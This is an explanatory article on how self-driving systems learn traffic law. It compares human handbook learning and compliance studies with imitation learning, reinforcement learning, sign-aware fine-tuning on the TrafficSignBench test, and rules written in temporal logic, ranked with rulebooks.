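# How self-driving systems learn traffic rules: human instruction versus driving data

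## What traffic rules demand and how people learn them

A self-driving system is a set of sensors, computers and software that steers a road vehicle and controls its speed. Traffic law applies to the vehicle whether a person or a computer drives it, and it varies by jurisdiction (the country, state or city whose rules apply). People learn most of the law from words, in a handbook or from a teacher, and then practise. Most self-driving systems learn from driving data, which are recordings, usually of human driving, that show what to do without stating any rule. These systems therefore learn the law only to the extent that the recorded drivers' behaviour reflects it.

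The alternative to driving data is instruction, meaning a rule conveyed in words or symbols, such as a handbook passage, a statute or a formula that an engineer writes. How much a machine could learn that way depends on what traffic rules contain. How well instruction works on people also matters, because machines are usually compared with human drivers, who are a lower standard than the handbook suggests.

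### The parts of a rule

California's stop-sign rule is one of the simplest traffic laws. Under Section 22450 of the California Vehicle Code (2024), a driver who approaches a stop sign at an intersection must stop at the limit line. If there is no limit line, the driver must stop before the crosswalk on the near side, and if there is no crosswalk either, at the entrance to the intersecting road. Most of the wording concerns where to stop, which a driver can work out only by looking at the paint on the road. The section sets no minimum time for the stop, and other parts of the code cover who goes next.

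Section 21453 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver facing a steady circular red light to stop and wait for a signal to proceed. As an exception, a driver who has stopped may turn right, or turn left from a one-way street onto another one-way street, unless a sign prohibits the turn. The turning driver must yield to pedestrians lawfully in the crosswalk and to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. Someone who has noticed only that people turn right on red has learned the exception but not its conditions.

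Traffic rules also have an order of priority. The Swedish driving-theory site ikorkort.nu teaches that a police officer's signal overrides traffic lights, lights override road signs, and signs override general rules such as giving way to the right. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the driver should go. Customs officials and road workers with a red flag have the same authority, so learners must also know whose signals override the lights.

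Some traffic laws cannot be broken down into precise conditions. Montana's basic speed rule, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), set no numerical limit. It required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", taking into account the traffic, the brakes, the vehicle's weight, the grade, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead. In March 1996 a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles per hour on a dry and almost empty highway. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's attorney general could not name one when the judges asked.

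In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision as unconstitutionally vague. The statute gave no rule for weighing one factor against another, and about 190 patrol officers each applied their own judgement, so a motorist could not know in advance which speed was an offence. By 1999 Montana had a limit of 75 miles per hour on its interstates, as Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

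Other parts of traffic law remain vague, however. The Montana judges left the offences of careless and reckless driving in place, and California's red-light rule, though fairly precise, still depends on what counts as an "immediate hazard" and gives no distance. Such terms are hard to express in formal logic. Human drivers rely on experience as well as the wording to interpret them.

### How people learn, and how well

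People usually learn to drive by studying the handbook, taking a theory test and then practising on the road, as Lu, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?*. Learners normally practise under supervision, then take a road test to get their licence. Many jurisdictions restrict new drivers at first and lift the restrictions in stages.

The theory test is short. *Many Drivers Can't Pass a Driver's License Test* (Fox Business) cites a 2011 report by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, according to which the average state test had 25 questions and a pass mark of 79%. California's test has 46 questions and requires 38 correct answers, according to *8 Commonly Missed Questions on the Written Drivers Test* (I Drive Safely, a driving school). Many people fail. Missouri's failure rate was 61.4%, although only 13 states could supply actual figures and officials estimated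 the rest.

Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* that the knowledge test includes rare signs and awkward right-of-way cases that seldom appear in collected driving data. A learner can know how to handle such a case years before meeting it on the road.

Many licensed drivers have forgotten much of this knowledge or never learned it well. In 2011, GMAC Insurance gave 5,130 licensed drivers 20 questions from state tests. The Washington Times (2011) reported an average score of 77.9%. According to CBS News, in *Drivers Test*, about 18% would have failed. Only 15% knew the correct response to a steady yellow light, and only a quarter could give a safe following distance.

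CarInsurance.com quizzed 500 drivers and found that 44% scored below the 80% most states require, with an average score of 75%. Drivers had the most trouble with questions about pedestrians and school buses, according to *Survey Reveals Drivers' Confusion About Pedestrians and School Buses* in School Transportation News. The two surveys' average scores are close, so the gap between 18% and 44% probably reflects their different pass marks more than differences between the drivers. Both surveys came from insurance businesses and tested people who had no particular reason to study, so they are rough evidence, but their results are similar.

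Knowing a traffic rule is different from obeying it. At 20 intersections without lights or stop signs, Robert Schneider's team at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee watched 364 drivers who had a chance to yield to someone crossing. One in six yielded as the law requires, according to Streetsblog's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* (2018).

For the *Driver Behavior Study*, the cycling advocacy group Bicycle Colorado and the camera company Obvio.AI monitored 196 intersections for half an hour each. About 16% of drivers (7,867 of 49,242) committed a violation, counting phone use and missing seatbelts. Nearly half the drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. Bicycle Colorado campaigns for the kind of camera enforcement that Obvio provides, and it picked sites where residents had raised safety concerns, so rates across the state are probably lower.

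Drivers stop more often at stop signs when other vehicles are nearby, and this pattern is more informative than the totals. AZ Bike Law's *Stop Sign Compliance* collects two studies from the 1980s by the psychologist S. J. McKelvie. In the 1986 study, most drivers stopped when another vehicle was nearby, but most only slowed when the road seemed clear. McKelvie counted a stop only if the car stood still for two seconds, which is longer than the law requires. Two years later, McKelvie and a co-author found that 15% of drivers complied when no other vehicles were present.

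Ignorance cannot explain much of this. *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, an observational study of California drivers under the same Section 22450, notes that every driver in the state must have come across its summary of the code, because everyone who wants to take the examination receives it. The study also distinguishes drivers who stop because they have internalised the norm from those who stop because they fear a penalty, though both stops look the same to a roadside observer.

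Good drivers do not necessarily know more than other drivers. A report by the Virginia Transportation Research Council describes six professional drivers who had gone 20 years without a preventable accident. They took a four-hour written exam on the rules of the road and highway safety, and five scored average to poor. Six drivers are too few to prove much, but the researchers' impression was that these drivers made more use of what they did know.

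Formal driver education does not appear to reduce crashes. In a review for Cochrane, which pools medical trials, Roberts (2001) compared teenagers who took driver education at school with teenagers who did not. In one trial, 27.5% of the taught group later crashed, compared with 26.7% of the controls. In another, the figures were 16% and 14.5%. Either difference could be due to chance. The courses led teenagers to get licences earlier, which may itself cause more of them to crash. Cochrane also found strong evidence that further education for licensed drivers does not reduce crashes or injuries.

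Williams, Preusser and Ledingham (2009), quoted in a research review by the American motoring association AAA, offer an explanation. The courses are short and mostly teach vehicle handling, and the pupils mainly want the licence. Attitudes and friends shape how they drive afterwards, and a few weeks of lessons have little effect on either.

These trials measured crashes, not violations, and the teenagers in the control groups still had to qualify for a licence to drive lawfully. The results count against extra hours of teaching as a safety measure, but they don't show how people would drive if nobody had ever told them the rules.

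### According with a rule and following it

Suppose a driver has stopped at every stop sign on the way to work for a year, and each time something was crossing. That record fits the rules "stop at stop signs" and "stop when something is coming" equally well. The two rules differ only at an empty junction, where, on McKelvie's evidence, most human drivers behave as if the second were the rule.

Philosophers discuss a general version of this problem. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes Saul Kripke's example of a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. That person may have been adding all along, or may have been "quadding", an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum for small numbers and 5 for all others. Every past answer fits both operations. They differ on 68 + 57, where adding gives 125 and quadding gives 5.

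Yamada (2010) notes in *Rule Following* that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, because a rule can be built from any condition that happened to hold at the time. Conforming to a rule therefore doesn't show that someone is following it. A sugar cube conforms to the rule "dissolve when thrown into water" without following it. A person can also follow a rule without conforming to it. Someone whose watch runs fast may take a pill every five hours while following the rule to take one every six. Similarly, a driver who runs a stop sign hidden behind a tree is still guided by the rule but didn't see the sign.

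The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the traffic light to distinguish observing a pattern of behaviour from accepting a rule. An onlooker can treat red as a sign that cars will stop, whereas a driver who accepts the rule treats red as a reason to stop, as Finnis (2007) recounts in *On Hart's Ways*. Shapiro points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that, on Hart's account, a ban on jaywalking can exist even though everyone jaywalks, because officials recognise it as law. An onlooker who only counted what pedestrians do would never discover the ban, and a machine that learns from driving data is in the same position.

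Accepting a rule in Hart's sense includes criticising people who break it. A car hardly needs to do that, so a weaker notion of following a rule is enough here. Yamada considers the proposal that someone follows the rule "if C, do A" when an experience of C would lead them to do A. Yamada rejects this as a full account, but it provides a workable test of whether the driving changes when the sign changes and the road and traffic stay the same.

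A driver who follows the rule and one who has learned the local habit act the same way while conditions stay the same. When a city puts a "no turn on red" sign at a corner where everyone has always turned, the first driver reads the sign and waits, while the second keeps turning. The difference also matters when the car crosses a border.

A handbook sentence states when a rule applies and what the exceptions are, so it excludes far more wrong readings than a year of commuting does. It does not exclude all of them, because, as Kripke's sceptic argues, an instruction is itself open to deviant readings. Many drivers, for example, seem to read "stop" as "slow to walking pace".

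### How machines learn to drive

The learned part of a driving system is its policy, which turns what the system senses into an action or a planned path. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce a human driver's actions. The training software compares the policy's output for a recorded scene with what the driver did next, then adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. Driving datasets contain violations, such as rolling through a stop sign, and the software treats these as correct examples.

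In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with numerical rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. A designer can penalize running a red light, so the policy can learn that law without examples of human driving. Self-play is a variant in which copies of the same policy drive all the simulated vehicles.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model can also output driving actions or paths. One model can therefore take in both a written rule and the road ahead, which makes it an obvious candidate for learning from a handbook. But Lu and colleagues observe that with the usual training sets, models learn driving knowledge only implicitly, from examples of driving decisions.

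Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which can include theory-test questions. Retrieval adds relevant passages of a document to the model's input without changing the model. Wei and colleagues try both, using the official handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. Engineers can also write a traffic rule in logic, called a formal rule, so that a computer can check whether a given path breaks it.

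An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording, without letting the model drive. It takes few resources, but a model scores well by matching the recorded driver, whether or not that driver obeyed the law. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions change what happens next. For example, a car that stops two metres past the line then has to deal with the pedestrian it has blocked.

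Automated driving systems on public roads differ mainly in whether a human must supervise them. A driver-assistance system, Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it. A robotaxi, at Level 4, drives itself within a defined area. If a Level 2 car runs a stop sign, the police can usually ticket the person behind the wheel, but a robotaxi normally has no human driver to ticket.

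## Learning rules by copying human driving

Imitation learning is the standard way to train a system that maps sensor data directly to a driving path (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026, *RedLight-VLA*). A system trained this way can fail to learn a traffic rule because the recorded drivers broke it, or because training didn't distinguish the rule from everything else they did.

### What the loss function measures

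For each recorded moment, the software feeds the policy inputs such as camera images, the car's speed and the planned route. A loss function turns the difference between the policy's output and the driver's actual behaviour into a single number, the loss. The software works out how each of the policy's internal numbers affects the loss and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over millions of recorded moments.

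Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, use a typical loss for the driving actions:

L(θ) = (1/T) Σ ‖â(t) − a\*(t)‖²

Here θ stands for the policy's internal numbers and T for the number of recorded moments. The driver's throttle and steering at moment t are a\*(t), and the policy's prediction is â(t). The formula squares the difference between the two and averages the result over all moments. Because it uses only predicted and recorded actions, the policy gets the lowest possible loss at moment t by running a red light if the driver ran it. Dagda and colleagues point out that such a loss measures agreement with the demonstrations, not compliance with the law, so they add rewards for obeying rules. Those rewards raised their model's pass rate on a set of encoded rules from 92.9% to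 97.6%.

A loss function can have many more terms without any of them specifying a traffic rule. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy at Waymo, the robotaxi company, on about 60 days of driving. Five terms compare the prediction with the recording: the car's position, a fine correction to that position, the area the car covers, its heading and its speed. With copying alone, the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them, so the team added terms that penalise hitting other road users, leaving the road and straying from the recorded line. Two more terms train the network to predict where other road users will go and which areas are road. A policy could run a red light at an empty junction without increasing any of the added terms.

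ChauffeurNet receives information about the rules through an overhead map that shows stop signs and crosswalks and shades each lane according to its traffic light and speed limit. But using this information lowers the policy's loss only where the recorded drivers' behaviour depended on it.

### Rules that seldom apply

Averaging gives every recorded moment the same weight, and at most moments no rule requires anything unusual. In an invented example, a policy makes 1,000 turns, one of them at a "no turn on red" sign, and its error on each ordinary turn is 1. If it obeys the sign, its error there is also 1, so its average is 1. If it ignores the sign, its error there is 10, and the average rises by less than 1%, to (999 × 1 + 10) / 1,000 = 1.009. A policy that ignores the sign but steers 1% more accurately through the other 999 turns has an average error of 0.999, which is lower than the law-abiding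 policy's.

A policy could still learn such a rule. A million recorded turns would include a thousand with the sign, and long training could reduce the error on those too. However, almost any small improvement to ordinary driving lowers the loss more than learning the rule would, and a developer who watches only the average loss would hardly notice that the policy ignores the sign.

The imbalance in real recordings is smaller but still large. In the data that Sudhakar and colleagues used, hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from rest in about 2.8%. They trained a vision-language-action model on images from a front camera and tried two remedies. The first gives a moment up to 15 times as much weight if the recorded driver braked or pulled away in the next few seconds. The second makes the model output the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line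 as well as a path. The labels for the light and stop line come from the car's existing perception software.

With both remedies, the predicted path crossed the stop line at a red light in 6.8% of cases, down from 7.3%. The error in the car's speed at the stop line fell by 12.7%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. When trained on about three quarters of the data, the improved model still crossed the line at red less often than the original model trained on all of it.

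These are modest gains from an open-loop test, and Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error. The traffic-light and stop-line labels alone also brought the red-light figure down to 6.8%. The team did not test the extra weighting alone on this measure, so there is no direct evidence that it made the model obey red lights more often. The test also counts an error only if the recorded driver stayed behind the line, so a model that copies a driver through a red light is not penalised. The researchers acknowledge that no weighting can teach a manoeuvre missing from the recordings.

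### Violations in the recordings

Giving more weight to the right moments does not help if the drivers broke the rule. In another invented example, 100 recorded drivers come to a stop sign. Twenty stop and 80 roll through at 8 km/h, and nothing in the policy's input distinguishes the two groups. A policy that outputs a single speed v has an average squared error of 0.2 × v² + 0.8 × (v − 8)². This error is smallest at the drivers' average speed, 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 km/h, so the policy learns to cross at a speed that none of them drove.

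| What the policy does | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Stops, as the law requires | 51.2 |
| Rolls through at 8 km/h | 12.8 |
| Rolls through at 6.4 km/h | 10.24 |

A policy that obeys the law has five times the loss of one that crosses at 6.4 km/h, so training would remove lawful behaviour from a policy that started with it.

Other loss functions produce different behaviour, but the car still doesn't stop reliably. Absolute error, which ChauffeurNet uses for speed, is smallest at the median, here 8 km/h. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a path and can represent several possible manoeuvres in the same scene instead of a single value. If such a policy learned the example perfectly, it would stop 20% of the time and roll through 80% of the time. If the software always chose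 the most probable action, as ChauffeurNet does with the car's next position, the car would roll through every time.

With more detailed inputs, a policy can copy human drivers more exactly without obeying the law more often. For example, a policy that receives the positions of other vehicles can learn to stop only when one is nearby, as most of McKelvie's drivers did.

In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues measured how well drivers obeyed two traffic rules in the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which contains more than 100,000 twenty-second recordings from six US cities. One rule was to stay at least three seconds behind the vehicle in front. A driver who kept the full gap scored 1, and one who kept half of it scored 0.5. The average score was 0.867, and just over half of the drivers kept the full gap throughout.

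The speed score was the speed limit divided by the vehicle's speed, capped at 1. The average was 0.967, and drivers kept strictly to the limit in just over 60% of cases. Almost all scores were above 0.75, the score for driving a third faster than the limit.

The distance figures are weak evidence of lawbreaking, because the three-second gap is a recommendation in the United States, not a law. The speed figures exclude vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit. This removes parked cars and traffic jams but also some lawful drivers, so the figures overstate how common speeding is among all vehicles. Even so, a policy that copied this traffic faithfully would often speed. The study did not measure stops, red lights or yielding.

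Bogdoll and colleagues argue that people bend rules slightly to keep traffic flowing, and that a self-driving car that ignores this can disturb the traffic around it, so they do not regard these deviations as errors to remove. Developers who agree can leave the violations in, but those who want a law-abiding car have to filter them out, which requires a definition of a violation that the recordings do not contain.

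### Misleading cues

Even if every recorded driver obeys the law, a policy can match their actions by relying on the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a lit brake light reliably predicts that the driver will be braking a moment later, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. But a hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains. According to *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), such a policy does very well on the recorded data but drives badly. Covering the light makes it drive better, even though it then has less information.

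Bansal and colleagues describe the same problem at a stop sign. Their policy receives the car's recent positions as an input. In the recordings, the driver is already slowing down as the sign gets close, so the policy can predict the stop by continuing the slowdown, without using the sign. When the policy is driving, nothing starts the slowdown, and the car never stops. To fix this, the team withheld the past positions in half of the training examples, so the policy had to predict the stop from other inputs, including the sign.

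In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found another shortcut in a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses a path. They trained it to imitate a hand-written driving program in the CARLA simulator. The program steers around roadworks only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data a car that has begun to steer around them always has a clear lane. The planner learned to use the car's angle as the cue to proceed. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees in front of oncoming traffic, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed.

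Testing a policy by comparing it with more recordings can miss such faults or even rank policies in the wrong order. The version of ChauffeurNet that only imitated stayed closer to the recorded drivers than the final version, but the final version drove far better when Bansal and colleagues let it control the car in simulation.

### Driving that fits more than one rule

The brake-light policy fits the recordings because the light and the hazard always appear together in them. Traffic rules can be just as hard to separate. If something was crossing at every recorded stop, as in the earlier example of the commute, "stop at stop signs" and "stop when something is coming" have the same loss under any loss function, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that. The policy may learn either rule, depending on factors unrelated to the law, such as the design of the network and which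 input is easier to use.

The two rules require different actions only at empty junctions, so only recordings from those junctions can help a system tell the rules apart. But most of McKelvie's drivers did not follow the correct rule there, so most of those recordings would support the wrong one.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found that a planner had learned to respond to the cones at roadworks and ignore the warning sign. In their simulator, the cones always stand behind a sign. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign, the planner no longer steered around the site. They blame the simulator's lack of variety and the rigid behaviour of the program that the planner copied, and they call for richer data.

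ChauffeurNet produced a more encouraging result. To check whether its behaviour depended on the stop sign itself, Bansal and colleagues ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs on the map, keeping everything else the same, and the policy behaved correctly in all of them. Even the version trained by imitation alone, with the car's past positions withheld in half of the examples, coped well with simple scenarios involving stop signs and red lights.

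Copying can therefore produce behaviour that depends on a sign, although conditions were favourable here. Stop signs are common, they appeared in the policy's input, and the team used recordings of what it calls expert driving, which probably contain fewer rolling stops than ordinary traffic.

### A test with 34 signs

Most signs are much rarer than stop signs. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a closed-loop test of 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, with an automatic checker for each sign. Most of the signs have equivalents in other countries. Some only end a restriction or duplicate another sign's legal effect, so there are 29 types of scenario. The scenarios cover priority, speed, obstacles (including closed or reserved lanes) and routing (such as no-entry signs and banned turns).

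The researchers placed the signs on road layouts from real maps of Moscow and arranged each scene so a planner would be unlikely to comply by accident. In priority scenes, a column of cars on the main road sets off just as the test car arrives. In routing scenes, the prohibited road is the shortest way to the destination. The test set has 5,800 scenes, 200 for each type. A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination, because if the car crashes halfway through a turn, it is unclear whether it would have complied.

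Smirnova and colleagues tested 17 planners. Eight were standard planners, and eight were the same planners with added hand-written constraints that forced them to obey the sign, for example by braking hard before a stop line. The last was PlanT-2, the planner from *PlanT 2.0*, fine-tuned on paths that followed the rules. The table shows the percentage of scenes that some of these planners passed.

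| Planner | Where its behaviour comes from | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (default version) | Hand-written formula | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| PlanT-2 | Imitation learning | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
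| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | Imitation of paths that obey the signs | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |
| CaRL with constraints | Reinforcement learning and hand-written rules | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |

The eight standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of scenes, but none of these scores measures what a policy learns from human driving. Only PlanT-2 learned by imitation, and it imitated a computer program. Five of the others are versions of IDM, a formula for following the car ahead, and two of these tied for the highest score. The remaining two, PPO and CaRL, learned by reinforcement learning. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained CaRL by rewarding it for completing its route and penalising infractions such as collisions and running red lights.

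The standard planners also seem to have had little or no information about the signs. Smirnova and colleagues describe them as working without explicit access to the traffic rules. They also write that planners in the benchmark receive structured information about signs, but in describing the models, they mention sign inputs only for the fine-tuned PlanT-2 and describe only the planners with constraints as having access to the target rule.

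The planners' original designs support the same conclusion. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that PlanT-2 receives stop signs, red or yellow lights and one of four speed limits as input. It has no input for no-entry signs or banned turns. The version of CaRL that Jaeger and colleagues trained in CARLA has inputs for traffic lights, stop signs and speed signs. A planner cannot avoid a closed road if nothing in its input marks the road as closed, so routing scores of about zero are unsurprising. The higher speed scores probably include many scenes in which the planner's usual speed happened to be legal.

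PlanT-2 also drove badly. It collided in 43.3% of scenes and reached its destination in only 56.1%, so it would have failed many scenes even if it had obeyed every sign. PlanT-2 learned in a different simulator from the one the benchmark uses, which may explain some of its poor driving.

### What fine-tuning changed

The fine-tuning that raised PlanT-2's score from 5.9% to 72.3% was still imitation learning. The loss compared the planner's paths and speeds with demonstrated ones and included no term for traffic rules. Smirnova and colleagues instead changed the planner's inputs and the demonstrations it imitated.

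Researchers gave PlanT-2 the type of each sign and a record of which sign was in force. To produce demonstrations, they ran the eight planners with constraints through 23,200 training scenes and kept only paths that obeyed the sign and reached the destination. They then selected the best of these for speed and comfort, which left 36,828 paths.

The researchers also emphasized rare rules by giving extra weight to the moments when a sign mattered and limiting each family of signs to a quarter of a training batch. They also kept the route from serving as a misleading cue. For signs that restrict the direction of travel, the route in the planner's input led down the prohibited road, so a planner that followed it would have matched the demonstrations badly.

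To check that the improvement depended on the signs, the researchers removed each sign's type from the input, leaving an unlabelled object. In 580 scenes, the pass rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. Compliance with the sign, whether or not the car arrived, fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. The road and the traffic had not changed, so the planner's behaviour depended on the type of sign. The only exception was at crosswalks, where the planner complied every time with or without the sign's type, presumably because it could respond to the road markings and the pedestrians.

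In most of the remaining failures, the fine-tuned planner obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of all 5,800 scenes, while the planner broke the rule in only 3.4%. It complied least often where it had to deal with other road users, in about 81% of scenes at crosswalks and at roundabouts.

### Whether imitation itself is at fault

The fine-tuning result is good evidence that a planner can learn to obey signs by imitation. With the same general method, PlanT-2 went from failing almost every scene to outscoring several of the planners with hand-written constraints, so most of the original failure came from the inputs and the data.

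Other research also suggests that the inputs a planner receives matter. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that public driving datasets rarely label traffic lights and signs in a structured way, although more than 55% of scenes in three benchmarks contain at least one light or sign. Several kinds of planner were given this information, and all drove better. The study measured general driving performance, so it does not show how much more often the planners obeyed the law.

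It is unclear how much each change contributed to PlanT-2's gain. Removing the sign types shows that the planner needs them, but not that they would be enough on their own. None of the 17 planners combines sign inputs with ordinary recordings of human driving. In the invented stop-sign example, a policy with perfect information about the sign would still have learned to roll through, because most of the drivers did.

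A planner's input can also contain part of a traffic rule. In *PlanT 2.0*, the input includes a stop sign only until the car has come to a complete stop. The simulator determines whether the car still has to stop, so the planner does not have to learn that. A camera image would not provide this information, because the sign looks the same before and after the stop.

Imitation is still partly at fault. The loss treats lawful and unlawful demonstrations alike, and a planner cannot use it to learn a rule that nobody has demonstrated. All 34 signs appeared in PlanT-2's training scenes, and only the maps in the test were new, so the benchmark does not show what the planner would do at an unfamiliar sign. Xu and colleagues see the dependence on expert data and the scarcity of rare events as structural limits of imitation. They recommend using imitation to give a policy a good start and then applying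 other methods.

Smirnova and colleagues used planners to generate the lawful demonstrations, rather than taking them from recordings of traffic. They first wrote the rule for each sign as computer code, then used that code to constrain the planners and to reject any path that broke the rule. PlanT-2 therefore learned by copying planners that were following instructions.

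## Writing traffic law as formal rules

Engineers can also check each path directly against hand-written rules, like those behind PlanT-2's demonstrations, before the car drives it. The rules then apply regardless of what the recorded drivers did, but someone has to decide beforehand exactly what the law means.

### From a legal text to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turn rules for German motorways into logic in four steps. They first collect the legal sources for a rule: the German road traffic regulation, court decisions and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic law. Next, they restate the rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it. They then define predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as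 "the other vehicle is in the same lane". Finally, they combine the predicates into a formula.

The formulas use temporal logic, which can express the order and timing of events. A "no turn on red" sign, for example, becomes:

G((red ∧ sign) → (¬enter W green))

Here "red" and "green" give the state of the light, "sign" means a "no turn on red" sign applies to the car, and "enter" means the car crosses the limit line at that moment. The symbol ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then", G for "at every moment", and W for "until". The formula means that whenever the light is red and the sign applies, the car does not enter the intersection until the light is green.

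Suppose the light turns green after four seconds. A path that crosses the line after two seconds breaks the rule, and a path that crosses after five satisfies it. A path on which the car never moves also satisfies it, because the formula only forbids crossing before the light turns green, so engineers need a separate rule against blocking traffic.

The definitions matter as much as the logic. If "enter" meant being anywhere inside the intersection, a car that entered on green and was still crossing when the light changed would break the rule.

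### How exceptions lengthen the formula

The general rule for red lights starts out shorter:

G(red → (¬enter W green))

This would prevent the right turns on red that California allows, so the exception and its conditions have to go in too:

G(red → (¬enter W (green ∨ (right ∧ stopped ∧ clear ∧ ¬sign))))

The symbol ∨ stands for "or". At a red light, the car now waits until either the light is green or the car is turning right, has stopped at the line, has a clear way and no sign forbids the turn. G means that this test applies at every moment, so if the car hesitates and a pedestrian steps out, it has to wait again.

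California also allows a left turn on red from one one-way street onto another, and a police officer can wave the car through:

G(red → (¬enter W (green ∨ officer ∨ ((right ∨ (left ∧ oneway)) ∧ stopped ∧ clear ∧ ¬sign))))

The formula has grown from three predicates to ten, but it still does not cover an officer who holds traffic at a green light. The term "clear" also needs its own long definition, including how close a vehicle must be to count as an immediate hazard.

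The German motorway formulas also grow as exceptions are added. When another vehicle cuts in, the safe-distance rule gives the car three seconds to restore the gap. The ban on driving faster than vehicles in the lanes to the left has three exceptions. A car may drive slightly faster than slow or queuing traffic on its left. The other two exceptions cover lanes separated by a broad line and cars on an access ramp.

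### Checking and repairing a path

A monitor is a program that evaluates the formulas over a planned path. Some versions of temporal logic let it calculate how far the path is from breaking a rule, which is called the path's robustness. Suppose the speed limit is 30 metres per second and the car plans to drive at 28, 29 and then 33. The margins are 2, 1 and −3. The limit applies at every moment, so the path's robustness is the smallest margin, −3. A negative number means the path violates the rule, and its size shows how serious the violation is.

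*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes software that repairs a planned path that would break a traffic rule, keeping as much of the original as it can. The software finds the moment of the first violation, then the last moment before it from which the car could still continue lawfully. It keeps the path up to that point and replaces the rest, choosing from the positions and speeds that the car can reach without breaking the rule. This usually takes less computation than the simplest alternative, which is to reject the whole path and plan another, and it avoids sudden changes of plan that might confuse other drivers. In an experiment with a real car, the software made the car halt before a stop line for the required time.

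*Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma and Yu, 2023) describes a system that detects and corrects violations, which raised overall compliance from 13.85% to 84.46%. That result depends on which rules the system encodes, so a car can score well while breaking laws that nobody has formalised.

Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, argue that carmakers should keep traffic rules in one explicit, central set. Many rules are now only implicit in scattered parts of a vehicle's software. They argue that a car with a central set can always comply unless other road users break the rules first. A car sometimes still has no lawful path, and its software must then choose which rule to break.

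### Ranking rules that conflict

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores how badly a path violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules. The planner compares paths on the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties.

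One of their examples is an obstacle in the car's lane. Four paths are available:

| Path | Stays blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Comes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: remains behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeezes past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: crosses the boundary | No | Yes | No |
| D: crosses it on a longer route | No | Yes | No |

If the rule against staying blocked ranks highest, path A is the worst. The choice between B and C then depends on which rule ranks next. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the car takes B and squeezes past. If the order is reversed, it crosses the boundary, and it takes C rather than D only because C is shorter.

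A ranking this simple can give the wrong legal answer. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 rules from German court decisions on the solid white line. One forbids drivers to cross the line to pass a vehicle waiting for oncoming traffic before turning left. A rulebook that always ranks getting past a blocked lane above staying behind the line would make the car cross. To comply, the software would have to recognise why the vehicle ahead has stopped.

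Scores also determine how a car breaks a rule when it has to. If the speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that must briefly exceed the limit gets the same score whether or not it slows down again. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest scoring the energy of the impact, so that the car brakes as hard as it can.

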